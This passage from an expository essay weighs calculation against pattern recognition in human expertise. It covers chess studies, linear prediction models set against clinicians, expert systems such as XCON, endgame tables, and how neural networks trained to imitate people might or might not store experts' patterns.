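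In *Expertise in complex decision making*, Connors, Burns and Campitelli repeated de Groot's study about 70 years later with 22 players and two positions. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, and both groups searched much faster than players in the earlier studies. Otherwise the results supported de Groot's conclusions. It is difficult to tell whether the speed comes from calculation or recognition, because a player who recognises good moves at once will also get through more positions per minute.

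Beginners may search less than experts do. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* reports a study of university students new to chess. Their ability to rebuild real positions explained 35 per cent of the differences in their ratings, while planning time did not predict their strength. This is some evidence for recognition, though planning time is a poor measure of how well a student plans.

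### Whether further thought improves the first idea

In the fire study, most commanders carried out the first action that came to mind. Chess researchers can measure how much worse players' moves would be if they did the same, by comparing a player's first idea with the move the player chooses after thinking.

In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues gave chess players tactical positions that had a clear best move. They used a chess program to score the move each player preferred at the start and at the end. Strong and weaker players both improved with further thought, on easy problems as well as hard ones. So even when an expert's first idea is good, search can improve on it. eSchool News' *Is the power of intuition overrated* (2012) presents the study as evidence against the popular advice to trust intuition.

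Very strong players may gain less from extra time in other positions. In the 2022 experiment by Medvegy and colleagues, which used both strategic and tactical positions, players below the top group chose better moves when they had more time, but the strongest players' moves were equally good with or without it. Raab and colleagues repeated the experiment with weaker players and report average expert ratings for moves chosen with and without time pressure.

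| Type of position | Rating under time pressure | Rating without time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical | 2.22 | 3.11 |
| Strategic | 2.41 | 2.75 |

The difference is larger in tactical positions, where search should help most because a single overlooked reply can ruin a move. However, Raab and colleagues found no significant effect when they analysed the differences between the two conditions, and concluded that the quick choices were no worse than the considered ones. The table's pattern is only weak evidence because there were just two positions of each type.

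### Four-in-a-row

Nobody can write down all the patterns a chess player might be using, so a researcher who estimates how far the player looks ahead has to rely on what the player says. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, avoided this problem by using a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, far too many to memorise, but a short list of features can describe what matters in them.

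Their model of a player has two parts. The first is a quick judgement of a position:

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢ is how often feature *i* appears among the player's pieces, *m*ᵢ is how often it appears among the opponent's, and *w*ᵢ is the weight the player gives it. There are five features: closeness to the centre, two adjacent pieces with room to make four, two separated pieces with room to make four, three in a row with the fourth square free, and four in a row. The full model also weighs a feature differently depending on whose turn it is.

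The second part is a search:

1. The model ignores some features at random, to imitate lapses of attention.
2. It judges the position after each legal move and drops the moves that look much worse than the best.
3. It takes the most promising line, considers the opponent's replies, and assumes that the opponent will choose the one that is worst for the player.
4. It updates its judgement, moves to whichever line now looks best, and repeats until it stops and plays.

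In an example from the paper, the model values one move at 2.3 at first sight and another at 1.8. It examines the first move because its value is higher, and finds a reply that reduces that value to 0.3. The second move now has the higher value, so the model examines it next.

Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted the model's ten settings to each of 40 people. It then correctly predicted 41 per cent of the moves left out of the fitting, when players had up to 36 squares available. The squares it chose were also similar to those players looked at, and people who knew the game could tell its play from a human's only 55 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Predictions got worse when the researchers removed the features, the search or the lapses of attention, which suggests that people use something like all three.

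They then followed 30 people through five sessions, about three and a half hours of play. The players gained 90 Elo points on average. According to the model, deeper planning added 36 points and overlooking fewer features added 46, while changes in the weights lowered their ratings by about 7. The model doesn't account for the remaining 15 points. By the last session, the players looked about one move further ahead, counting moves by both sides. They also played faster, so the extra depth didn't come from taking longer.

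The same trends appeared among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games. These users also improved their weights, perhaps because they started with worse ones.

This is the clearest evidence that players search deeper as they improve, but better recognition may be one cause of the deeper search. In a memory test, people who had trained on the game were better than newcomers at rebuilding the features that the model uses. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice helps players see these features faster, so they can judge more positions in the same time and look further ahead.

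Looking further ahead did not always help. When 30 other people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move, they looked an estimated 0.6 moves further ahead with 20 seconds than with 5, but played no better. According to the model, this is because they also overlooked more features when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit. We would expect such a small increase in depth if the number of positions multiplies at every step.

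Estimates of how far ahead players search depend on the model. The model estimates that most players look four to six moves ahead, which is more than people report and more than other studies have found. A version that stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change gives lower estimates, though they still increase with practice.

The game also differs from chess in that its important features are easy to see. The model plays like a person using only five features and a search, without a library of positions, and the "experts" had only hours of practice. Chess has many features that players learn only through long experience or teaching, and van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of them to explain more of the difference between players in chess than in this game.

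### When a familiar pattern gets in the way

If patterns guide search, they should sometimes guide it badly. In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps people from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After five puzzles that needed the same long method, more than 80 per cent of people used it on puzzles with a much shorter solution. On a later puzzle that only the short method could solve, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of a later group that had not practised the long method.

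Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested whether this happens to experts. They showed chess players a position with two ways to win and asked for the shorter. One was the smothered mate, a five-move win that every good player knows. The other was less familiar and took three moves. In a second version, one black bishop stood on a different square, so the smothered mate no longer worked but the shorter win still did.

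| Players | Found the shorter win when the smothered mate was possible | Found it when the smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | Not in the main test | 63% |
| Class B | Not in the main test | 13% |
| Class C | Not in the main test | 0% |

Masters facing the first version did about as well as class B players facing the second. The familiar pattern had lowered their performance by roughly three standard deviations of skill, or 600 Elo points. The groups were small, with six to 11 players at each of the top four levels. The effect surprised other experts. Twelve strong players who saw both solutions guessed that 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter win.

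All the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for something quicker. Those who failed looked for about eight or nine seconds, at least as long as those who succeeded, so Bilalić and colleagues ruled out lack of effort. But when the smothered mate was unavailable, masters took 44 seconds on average to find the shorter win, and candidate masters took two minutes. Many of the players who failed may therefore have stopped searching too soon, because the familiar pattern had already given them a solution that worked.

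A chess player's first idea seems to misdirect the search for alternatives. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recorded chess players' eye movements. The players believed they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for their first idea.

In a more natural test from the 2008 experiments, players had up to five minutes to find the best move in several tactical positions. In the four harder ones, international masters and grandmasters found the best move 92 per cent of the time, masters 69 per cent and candidate masters 35 per cent. Some of this gap came from better first ideas, since the top group saw the best move immediately in half of all cases, compared with 9 per cent for candidate masters. But the top group was also better at recovering from a worse first idea. In three of the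 positions, the top group recovered in 11 of 12 cases, masters in 13 of 24 and candidate masters in 11 of 32. Knowing more patterns doesn't seem to make players more rigid, at least within chess. The strongest players probably also know the less familiar solution better, so they need less search to find it.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that the effect was limited when the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided the blunder, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere. Search is evidently good at exposing a familiar move that fails, but it is less reliable at finding a better move when the familiar one works, because the player finds no reason to keep looking.

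### What each contributes

Recognition seems to help most at the beginning and end of a line of thought. Players use it first to pick out moves worth considering and then to judge the final position. Gobet's Swiss masters spent about a minute familiarising themselves with a position before they began to calculate, while class B players spent more than four minutes. Holding found in his own experiments that stronger players judge positions better, including positions they have only imagined, and both sides accept this result.

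Search lets experts check whether a familiar pattern works in the position at hand. The two versions of Bilalić's problem differ in the position of one bishop, and the same well-known sequence wins in one and fails in the other. A player who relied on the pattern alone would play it in both. Players can find the difference by calculating the moves, which is probably why extra time seems to help most in tactical positions.

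Gobet tried to estimate how much of the Swiss players' success came from calculation and how much from recognition. Their ratings explained 29.2 per cent of the differences in the quality of the moves they chose. After he removed the effects of search depth and the number of positions examined, ratings still explained 17.6 per cent. About three fifths of the advantage of a higher rating was therefore unrelated to how much the players searched. That figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of recognition's share, because it may include other abilities, and some of the search that Gobet removed may itself have depended on patterns. The estimate also comes from a single position.

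A fixed percentage for calculation and recognition would be misleading, because one can replace the other. Chess computers of the time matched human masters by examining vastly more positions, much as Korf's cube program could use smaller tables if it searched longer. People search too slowly to do this. A hundred positions before a move is a lot for a grandmaster, and a search that small is useful only if nearly all the positions are worth examining. The procedure for looking ahead is short and general, but at human speed it needs a large store of learned patterns to work well.

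## Attempts to write expertise down as rules or formulas

A short procedure other than look-ahead search might still match an expert, in chess or in other fields. The most direct way to find out is to write one and compare its results with the expert's. Social scientists have done this with simple formulas since the 1920s, and programmers with collections of rules since the 1970s. A one-line formula beats the professionals in some fields, while in others the collections have grown to thousands of rules.

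### Adding up cues

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would reoffend if paroled. He picked 21 facts about each man, such as his age, the type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, gave one point for each favourable fact, and added them up. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points (Recht 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*).

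Burgess also compared the sum with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists.

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Sum of points, with ten as the pass mark | 86% | 51% |

The sum did at least as well as either psychiatrist in both columns, although the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" and the sum had to classify everyone.

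In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of professionals with fixed rules, in which both received the same information and there were only a few possible outcomes. The rule almost always predicted at least as well as the professional. Recht cites two later reviews that agree. In one, covering 136 predictions, the rule was clearly better in 46 per cent of cases, the professional was clearly better in under 6 per cent, and the rest were close. In the other, covering 48, the rule was clearly better in 52 per cent and the professional in 10 per cent. The most recent review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), looks only at crime. It combined 31 studies with 45,673 judgements and found that scores from risk assessment tools predicted violent,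 sexual and general offending better than unaided judgement did.

Most of these rules are weighted sums:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

Each *x* is a cue, such as a test result, and each *w* is that cue's weight. The model of four-in-a-row players used the same kind of formula to evaluate a position quickly.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives the example of two applicants to graduate school. One has a test score of 750 and an average grade of 3.3, and the other has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants score between 500 and 800 on the test and have grades between 3.0 and 4.0, so both measures can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over those ranges. The first applicant then gets 0.83 for the test and 0.30 for grades, and the second gets 0.60 and 0.70. With equal weights, the second applicant ranks higher, with a total of 1.30 against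 1.13. The first ranks higher only if the test counts at least 1.7 times as much as grades. An admissions officer who weighs the two by feel may use one ratio in the morning and another in the afternoon.

Recht explains why such wavering is costly. Suppose that a share *q* of the people with a certain set of cues offend again, and that a forecaster gives each of them a probability *p*. If we score forecasts by their squared error, the average error is

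*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right is the same for every forecaster, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If 30 per cent of the group reoffend, someone who always forecasts 0.3 has an average error of 0.21. Someone who forecasts 0.1 for half the group and 0.5 for the other half, with no valid reason for the difference, has an average error of 0.25, even though those forecasts also average 0.3.

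This argument shows that past rates are hard to beat, but not that a short formula is enough. The ideal forecaster would have a table with the rate for every combination of cues, which would be a pattern library. For Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts, the table would need about two million (2²¹) entries. Burgess had records of only 1,000 men, too few to fill more than a tiny fraction of it. The sum avoids this problem by assuming that each fact counts the same whatever the other facts are. That is surely false in some cases, but it lets every man's record help predict the outcome for every other man.

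Professionals object that they notice things the formula leaves out. In Meehl's example, a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will make a better prediction than the table. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction*, a 1993 paper, likewise proposes that whether people or models predict better depends on how much contextual information there is and whether the model has it too. Meehl accepted that professionals can spot such exceptions, but wanted a count of how often they turned out to be right. People who override a formula whenever a case feels special will probably do so far more often than real exceptions occur.

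Recht calls the contest "a rigged game", because scoring by averages practically guarantees that a method built on averages will win. The contest also excludes open-ended questions, such as what might be wrong with a patient nobody has yet examined. Meehl thought professionals were indispensable for such questions. The third claim was that no compact procedure would do as well. So these studies refute it only for the last step of certain tasks, after someone has chosen and recorded the cues.

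### A model that beats the person it copies

Setting a formula's weights usually requires records of past outcomes. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested a method that needs only the expert's opinions. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from neurotic to psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Goldberg modeled each psychologist as the weighted sum of the scales that best reproduced that person's ratings. He then compared both the psychologists and their models with the hospitals' diagnoses, which he had not used to set the weights.

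For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist. The models' scores had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.28 for the psychologists. The models also tended to do better on patients that weren't used to build them. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was more accurate than the psychologist 72 per cent of the time.

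A formula from earlier research on judgement shows where the difference comes from:

*r*(judge) = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*r*(model) = *G* *R*ₑ

| Symbol | Meaning | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| *R*ₑ | How well the best weighted sum of the scales predicts the diagnosis | 0.46 |
| *R*ₛ | How well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings | 0.77 |
| *G* | Correlation between those two weighted sums | 0.68 |
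| *C* | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained | 0.08 |

The model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The psychologist followed the same weighted sum imperfectly, which multiplies this by 0.77 and leaves 0.24. The second term, about 0.05, is the accuracy the psychologist gained by departing from the sum in ways that matched the diagnosis, perhaps by recognising informative combinations of scores. Departing from the sum therefore lowered accuracy by about 0.07 and raised it by 0.05. Most of the departures presumably came from tiredness, distraction and changes of mood, which can't be related to what is wrong with the patient.

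A formula that added three of the questionnaire's scales and subtracted two others reached a correlation of 0.44, while the best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39. The formula did better even though the task should have suited pattern recognition. Psychologists who used the questionnaire believed that its meaning lay in combinations of scores, which is why Meehl had chosen it for research. The small positive value of *C* suggests that the 29 psychologists picked up some real combinations.

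Averaging also removes random errors. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, higher than the ratings of a typical psychologist or a typical model. Modelling this average did not improve it, as we would expect if there was little inconsistency left to remove. But this method needs 29 people to judge every patient.

The gain from modelling experts is small in other fields too. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies of such models, covering 52 tasks from weather forecasting to predicting bankruptcies. The models were more accurate than the people in 42 tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, with a plausible range for experts of −0.07 to 0.10. Correcting for measurement error in a subset of the studies gave larger gains. Kaufmann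 and Wittmann excluded studies in which people received feedback on their accuracy, because they thought such feedback was rare in real life. Feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for reliable intuition, so the review provides little evidence about experts who have received it.

### Weights that hardly matter

Goldberg's explanation was that the model applies the expert's policy without the expert's inconsistency. If so, the expert's weights should work better than other weights. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested this in 1974 by choosing weights at random, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction, so that better grades, for example, always raised an applicant's score. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. Dawes's 1979 article reports the results as correlations with the true outcome.

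| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
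| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better than both. The judges seem to have contributed useful knowledge of which cues matter in these tasks and in which direction, but their sense of how much each one matters added nothing.

Weights matter so little because differently weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank people similarly. If *X* and *Y* are unrelated cues on the same scale, the sums *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation is higher when the cues are positively related, as test scores and grades usually are.

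Even weights calculated from past outcomes can be worse than equal ones. When researchers calculated weights from some of the students and tested them on others, the correlation with grades was 0.57, compared with 0.60 for equal weights. They had only 90 students for ten cues, so the calculated weights partly reflected chance patterns in the sample. Dawes suggests having at least 15 or 20 cases for each cue. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per scale, and its calculated weights did much better than equal ones, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34.

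The ellipses come from an experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson, who gave each ellipse a value calculated from its size, shape and shade with the formula *ij* + *jk* + *ik*. Every term is a product, so the effect of each feature depends on the other two. But a simple sum of the three features still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value, because increasing any feature always raised the value. Dawes argues that sums work well whenever the cues behave this way. Chess pieces often don't behave this way, since a bishop's worth depends on its square and on the pawns around it.

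People still have to choose and measure the cues. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each sample, and then judged how severe the disease was. Their overall judgements had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a weighted sum of their feature ratings did predict survival. The formula replaced the doctors' way of combining the features, but it still needed their ratings, and rating a feature probably depends on having seen many slides.

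Professionals have been slow to accept such formulas. Dawes knew of a hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors. People remember the errors that any doctor would have caught, even when a formula makes fewer errors than doctors do.

### Rules that stop at one cue

Some rules use a single measure instead of adding several up. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right about 74 per cent of the firms on average. Dawes points out that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80 per cent correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

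Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed that people themselves often decide for one reason. Their best-known rule, take-the-best, judges which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants:

1. Rank the cues by how often each one points to the right answer when it distinguishes between the two things.
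2. Look at the best cue. If one city has a team in the top football league and the other does not, choose the city with the team and stop.
3. If the cue does not distinguish between them, go to the next one.
4. If no cue does, guess.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the rule with other methods on 20 data sets. They set up each method on half of the data and tested it on the other half. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group's Simple Heuristics*, describes this contest as one of the more interesting parts of their 1999 book.

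| Method | Cues examined, on average | Correct on the data used to set it up | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Sum with equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Sum with calculated weights (regression) | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best, but its accuracy fell the most on new ones, for the same reason that calculated weights failed on the 90 students. Many of the data sets were small, and regression's accuracy would fall less with more cases to learn from. The differences on new data are also only a few percentage points. The contest shows that a rule can ignore most of the information and lose almost no accuracy, but not that ignoring information is generally an advantage. It compared only formulas, so we can't learn from it whether experts use such rules.

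### XCON and the cost of many rules

Programmers who tried to copy whole skills, rather than single predictions, needed far more than a few cues. From the 1970s they built expert systems, programs that apply many if-then rules collected from experts. One of the most successful was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building in 1978 for the computer maker Digital Equipment.

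Digital sold its VAX computers as collections of parts that customers could combine in many ways. Technicians checked each order for missing or incompatible parts and worked out where everything would go in the cabinets. A program called XCON took over this job. A typical rule applied when the program was assigning power supplies. If a cabinet held a module and had space for the module's power supply, and a suitable one was available, the program put it in that cabinet.

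McDermott learned the basics from manuals and from interviews with the technicians. They could describe the main steps of the job and their usual sequence, but had more trouble listing the exceptions. A first version with about 250 rules could handle simple orders. The technicians then looked at its mistakes and explained what it should have done, which brought out knowledge that direct questions had missed, and McDermott added rules.

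XCON had fewer than 800 rules when Digital began to use it in 1980, about 3,300 by late 1983 and more than 6,200 by 1987. By then its maintainers expected to change about half of the rules every year, and they had to test each change because new rules could interfere with old ones. Even so, by the mid-1980s the program had processed tens of thousands of orders, nearly all of them correctly, and one common estimate put the savings at $25 million a year.

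Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford who helped create expert systems, called the slow work of getting rules out of experts the "knowledge-acquisition bottleneck." Computers could already apply thousands of rules quickly, but someone had to sit with an expert for months, turn what the expert said into rules, find the cases where the rules failed, and go back with more questions.

Much of XCON's growth came from Digital bringing out new computers and parts and extending the system to more of its product lines. The number of rules therefore reflects how much there was to know about Digital's catalogue at least as much as what any one technician knew, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the technicians' skill consisted of thousands of separate patterns. Short formulas go out of date too, as Recht notes, but recalculating a few weights is easier than revising 3,000 rules.

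### Dreyfus's objection

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that expert systems had a deeper problem than slow interviews. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer and mathematician, argued that people follow rules mainly when they are beginners. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor recommends. With practice, the driver starts to notice the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and eventually changes gear without thinking. The brothers described five stages from novice to expert, and argued that experts respond to whole situations that resemble earlier ones. An expert asked to state rules for an interviewer will go back to beginners' rules, so a program made from them should perform worse than the expert.

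The Dreyfus brothers also had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding numbers that came about once a second. Kaplan still more than held his own. The adding should have left him little attention for calculating moves, so the result supports the view that a strong player can play well by recognition. But the experiment involved only one player, and it can't show how much better he would have played without the adding.

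This description of experts fits much of the evidence from chess players and fire commanders. The conclusion about programs is less secure. First, people can follow a rule without being able to state it, as children do when they speak grammatically. Goldberg's psychologists believed they were reading complex patterns, but a weighted sum reproduced most of what they did. Second, a formula may predict as well as a doctor who never uses one.

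A rule base can be large because its programmers divided up the knowledge badly, so its size doesn't show that the knowledge is irreducible. Suppose a catalogue has 100 parts, and someone writes a rule for each of the 4,950 pairs to say whether the two parts fit together. If parts fit whenever their plugs match, a 100-line list of each part's plug and one general rule could replace them, and a new part would add one line instead of 100 rules. XCON's rules mixed facts about particular parts with instructions about what to do next, and Digital reorganised the program in the late 1980s partly to separate them. Later configuration programs went further, describing what each part needs and provides and using a general procedure to fit the parts together.

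*Learning 10,000 Chunks* (Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell, 1992) describes a program that started with about 1,800 rules and added some 10,000 more by storing the results of its own problem-solving. The extra rules saved it from working out the same things again, as memorised sequences do for a speedcuber. Someone who saw only the final rules would greatly overestimate their description length.

### Michie's human window

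Chess endgames are a cleaner test because computers can solve them completely. A program starts from every position in which the game is over and works backwards, marking each earlier position as won, lost or drawn and recording how many moves the result takes. The resulting tables now give the right answer for every position with seven or fewer pieces.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, saw that researchers could use these tables to study what people can and can't know about a task. Nobody could memorise a table of perfect play, or carry out the calculations of a short program that plays perfectly by searching to the end of the game. Michie called the range between these extremes the "human window", where a method is small enough for a person to remember and quick enough to apply. Description length measures only the size of a method, not how long a person would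 take to apply it.

A king and pawn against a lone king falls well inside the window. Allowing for mirror images, the pawn can be on 24 squares and each king on 64, and either player may be next to move, so there are 24 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 196,608 arrangements, some of them illegal. Players manage with a few ideas. For example, if the pawn is not on the edge of the board and has not passed the fourth row, the side with the pawn wins once its king reaches any of three squares two rows ahead of the pawn, unless the other king can take the pawn at once. In the late 1970s, programmers wrote complete and correct methods for this endgame with a few dozen rules.

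A queen against a rook is much harder. The side with the queen usually wins, and textbooks gave a method. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, built a table for this endgame and used it to defend with the rook against Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion. Browne had 50 moves to capture the rook or give checkmate. He failed, although perfect play would have won from the starting position in 31. He studied the endgame for a couple of weeks, tried again, and succeeded on the fiftieth move.

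Textbooks advised defenders to keep the rook close to the king, and most human opponents did. The table often moved the rook away, and Browne had few patterns for that. The textbook method worked well enough against people that nobody had found out how incomplete it was. Similarly, Thompson's table showed in 1983 that two bishops nearly always beat a knight, although it can take 66 moves. Most authorities had considered this ending a draw if the defender could reach a certain fortress. Specialists who studied the table could describe stages of the win, but could not reduce all of it to a method that a player could learn.

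Michie also wanted to know whether a computer could find the missing rules. In 1978 he challenged the Australian computer scientist Ross Quinlan to find a rule for telling whether, in some positions with a rook against a knight, the side with the knight was lost within a given number of moves. Quinlan wrote a program called ID3, which learns a tree of tests from examples. At each step, it picks the test that best separates the lost positions from the others. The resulting trees were accurate and much faster than a search, but chess players could not understand them. Quinlan spent most of his effort devising the features for the program to test, and as in the medical studies, this was the part that needed a person.

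Alen Shapiro, a student of Michie's, got a more readable result by dividing the problem up first. Shapiro worked on endings with a king and a pawn one step from promotion against a king and rook. A chess expert split the main question, whether the side with the pawn can win, into smaller ones, such as whether the rook can safely capture the pawn. The program then learned a small tree for each question. The answers were all correct, and a person could follow every tree. This is the best support for the reply to Dreyfus, because the same kind of program produced an obscure rule or a clear one depending on how someone had divided the task. But Shapiro needed an expert to divide it, and the endgame had only four pieces, so a whole game of chess may not divide as neatly.

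### Where short rules work

Short rules have an advantage when outcomes are largely random. In the psychiatric study, the best weighted sum had a correlation of only 0.46 with the diagnosis, and adding three scales and subtracting two reached 0.44. A more complicated rule could improve much on that only by finding combinations that the sum misses, and each combination is hard to learn when most of the variation is noise. An exception that applies to one patient in 500 would come up about twice in Goldberg's sample, which is too few to tell whether it was real, and ignoring it would hardly change the rule's average performance.

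Chess endgames involve no randomness, so a single example is enough to prove an exception to a rule, and ignoring that exception can lose the game. A weighted sum of features would give nearly the same score to the two versions of Bilalić and colleagues' chess problem, although the smothered mate works in only one of them. Players who know more exceptions, or can find them by calculation, therefore have an advantage over players who follow general rules.

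The number of cues matters less than how they combine. Burgess used 21 cues and only had to add them up, because a steady job is a good sign whatever a man's age. The queen and rook endgame has only four pieces, but the value of each piece's square depends on where the other three stand. When cues interact like this, each added cue multiplies the number of cases to learn, unless someone finds a way to divide the task into parts that can be solved separately. Configuring computers and Shapiro's endgame both turned out to divide fairly well. For ordinary chess positions, nobody has found a division that lets a person play like a master from a short list of rules. Generations of players have had good reason to look for one, so their failure to find it is evidence for the third claim.

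## Whether learning from human experts passes on their way of working

To build expert systems, programmers had to interview people to learn their rules. Programmers can now train a neural network on records of what people did. In behaviour cloning, the network receives a situation and predicts what the demonstrator did next. A training program then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the demonstrator's choice slightly more probable. Large language models begin their training in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote.

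If human skill consists largely of stored patterns, one might expect a network that learns from skilled people to store them too. The argument has four steps:

1. Experts' outputs, such as chess moves and diagnoses, depend on a large pattern library.
2. Programmers train a network to predict those outputs.
3. Accurate prediction requires the network to distinguish the same situations that experts distinguish.
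4. The network will therefore hold a similar library.

The first step is well supported for chess, although players also calculate. It fails for some other skills. For example, a network could predict the ratings of Goldberg's clinical psychologists fairly well from a weighted sum of questionnaire scores, without storing a library of patterns. The second step is only partly true of most networks, because their training data come from people of mixed ability and programmers often then train them for a different goal.

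### What accurate prediction requires

The usual measure of error in a prediction is the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what the person actually did. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A network that gave the actual move a probability of 37 per cent has a loss of one nat. Averaged over many people in the same situation,

expected loss = −Σ *p* ln *q* = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p*‖*q*),

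where *p* is the share of people who choose each move and *q* is the probability that the network gives it. *H* is the entropy of human behaviour, a measure of how much people's choices vary. Training can't reduce it unless the network gets more information, such as the players' ratings. *D* is the divergence of the network from people, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match exactly.

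Suppose that 60 per cent of players choose one move, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent a third. The entropy of their choices is 0.90 nats. A network that gives each of these moves a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10 nats, so its divergence from the players' choices is 0.20 nats.

Under this formula, a network lowers its loss by separating situations that people treat differently. In Bilalić and colleagues' chess problem, whether the smothered mate works depends on which square one bishop is on. If every player chose the mate in the first version and another move in the second, a network that could not tell the versions apart could do no better than give each move a probability of 50 per cent. Its loss would then be 0.69 nats every time.

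A network could tell chess positions where a mate succeeds from those where it fails either by storing such positions or by working out whether the mate succeeds. The training formula includes only the final probabilities, so it rewards both methods equally. A network might therefore make every distinction that an expert makes without storing a pattern for each one.

### Rare patterns

A low average loss also reveals little about unusual cases. Take a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 positions, and suppose that a network without it loses an extra 2 nats whenever it comes up. That is a bad error, since the network then gives the human move only about a seventh of the right probability. But it raises the average loss by just

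2 / 100,000 = 0.00002 nats.

Training gains little by removing an error of 0.01 nats that affects one position in 500, so the network will probably learn such a rare pattern late or never, even if the pattern decides the game whenever it occurs.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues developed this idea into a theory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They assume that networks learn separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that the *k*th most common piece is useful with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(*α*+1)). The avoidable loss is a sum over the pieces the network has not learned, so once it has learned the *n* most common ones, this loss is proportional to *n*^(−*α*). They also suggest that the time to learn a piece may be inversely proportional to its frequency, so a piece a thousand times rarer would take a thousand times as long.

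They tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency and *α* = 0.4. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency and picked up each one fairly suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. For this value of *α*, the theory implies that a network trained on ten times as much data learns about five times as many pieces but only halves its avoidable loss.

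The theory fits real text less well. As language models grow, their predictions of a given token usually improve at several different sizes, as if many pieces contributed. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly the loss falls with more training steps. Michaud and colleagues also count algorithms as pieces, alongside patterns. Their example is addition, where memorising the answers becomes very inefficient for large numbers. Learning in order of frequency is therefore compatible with a library of patterns, a set of compact procedures or a mixture.

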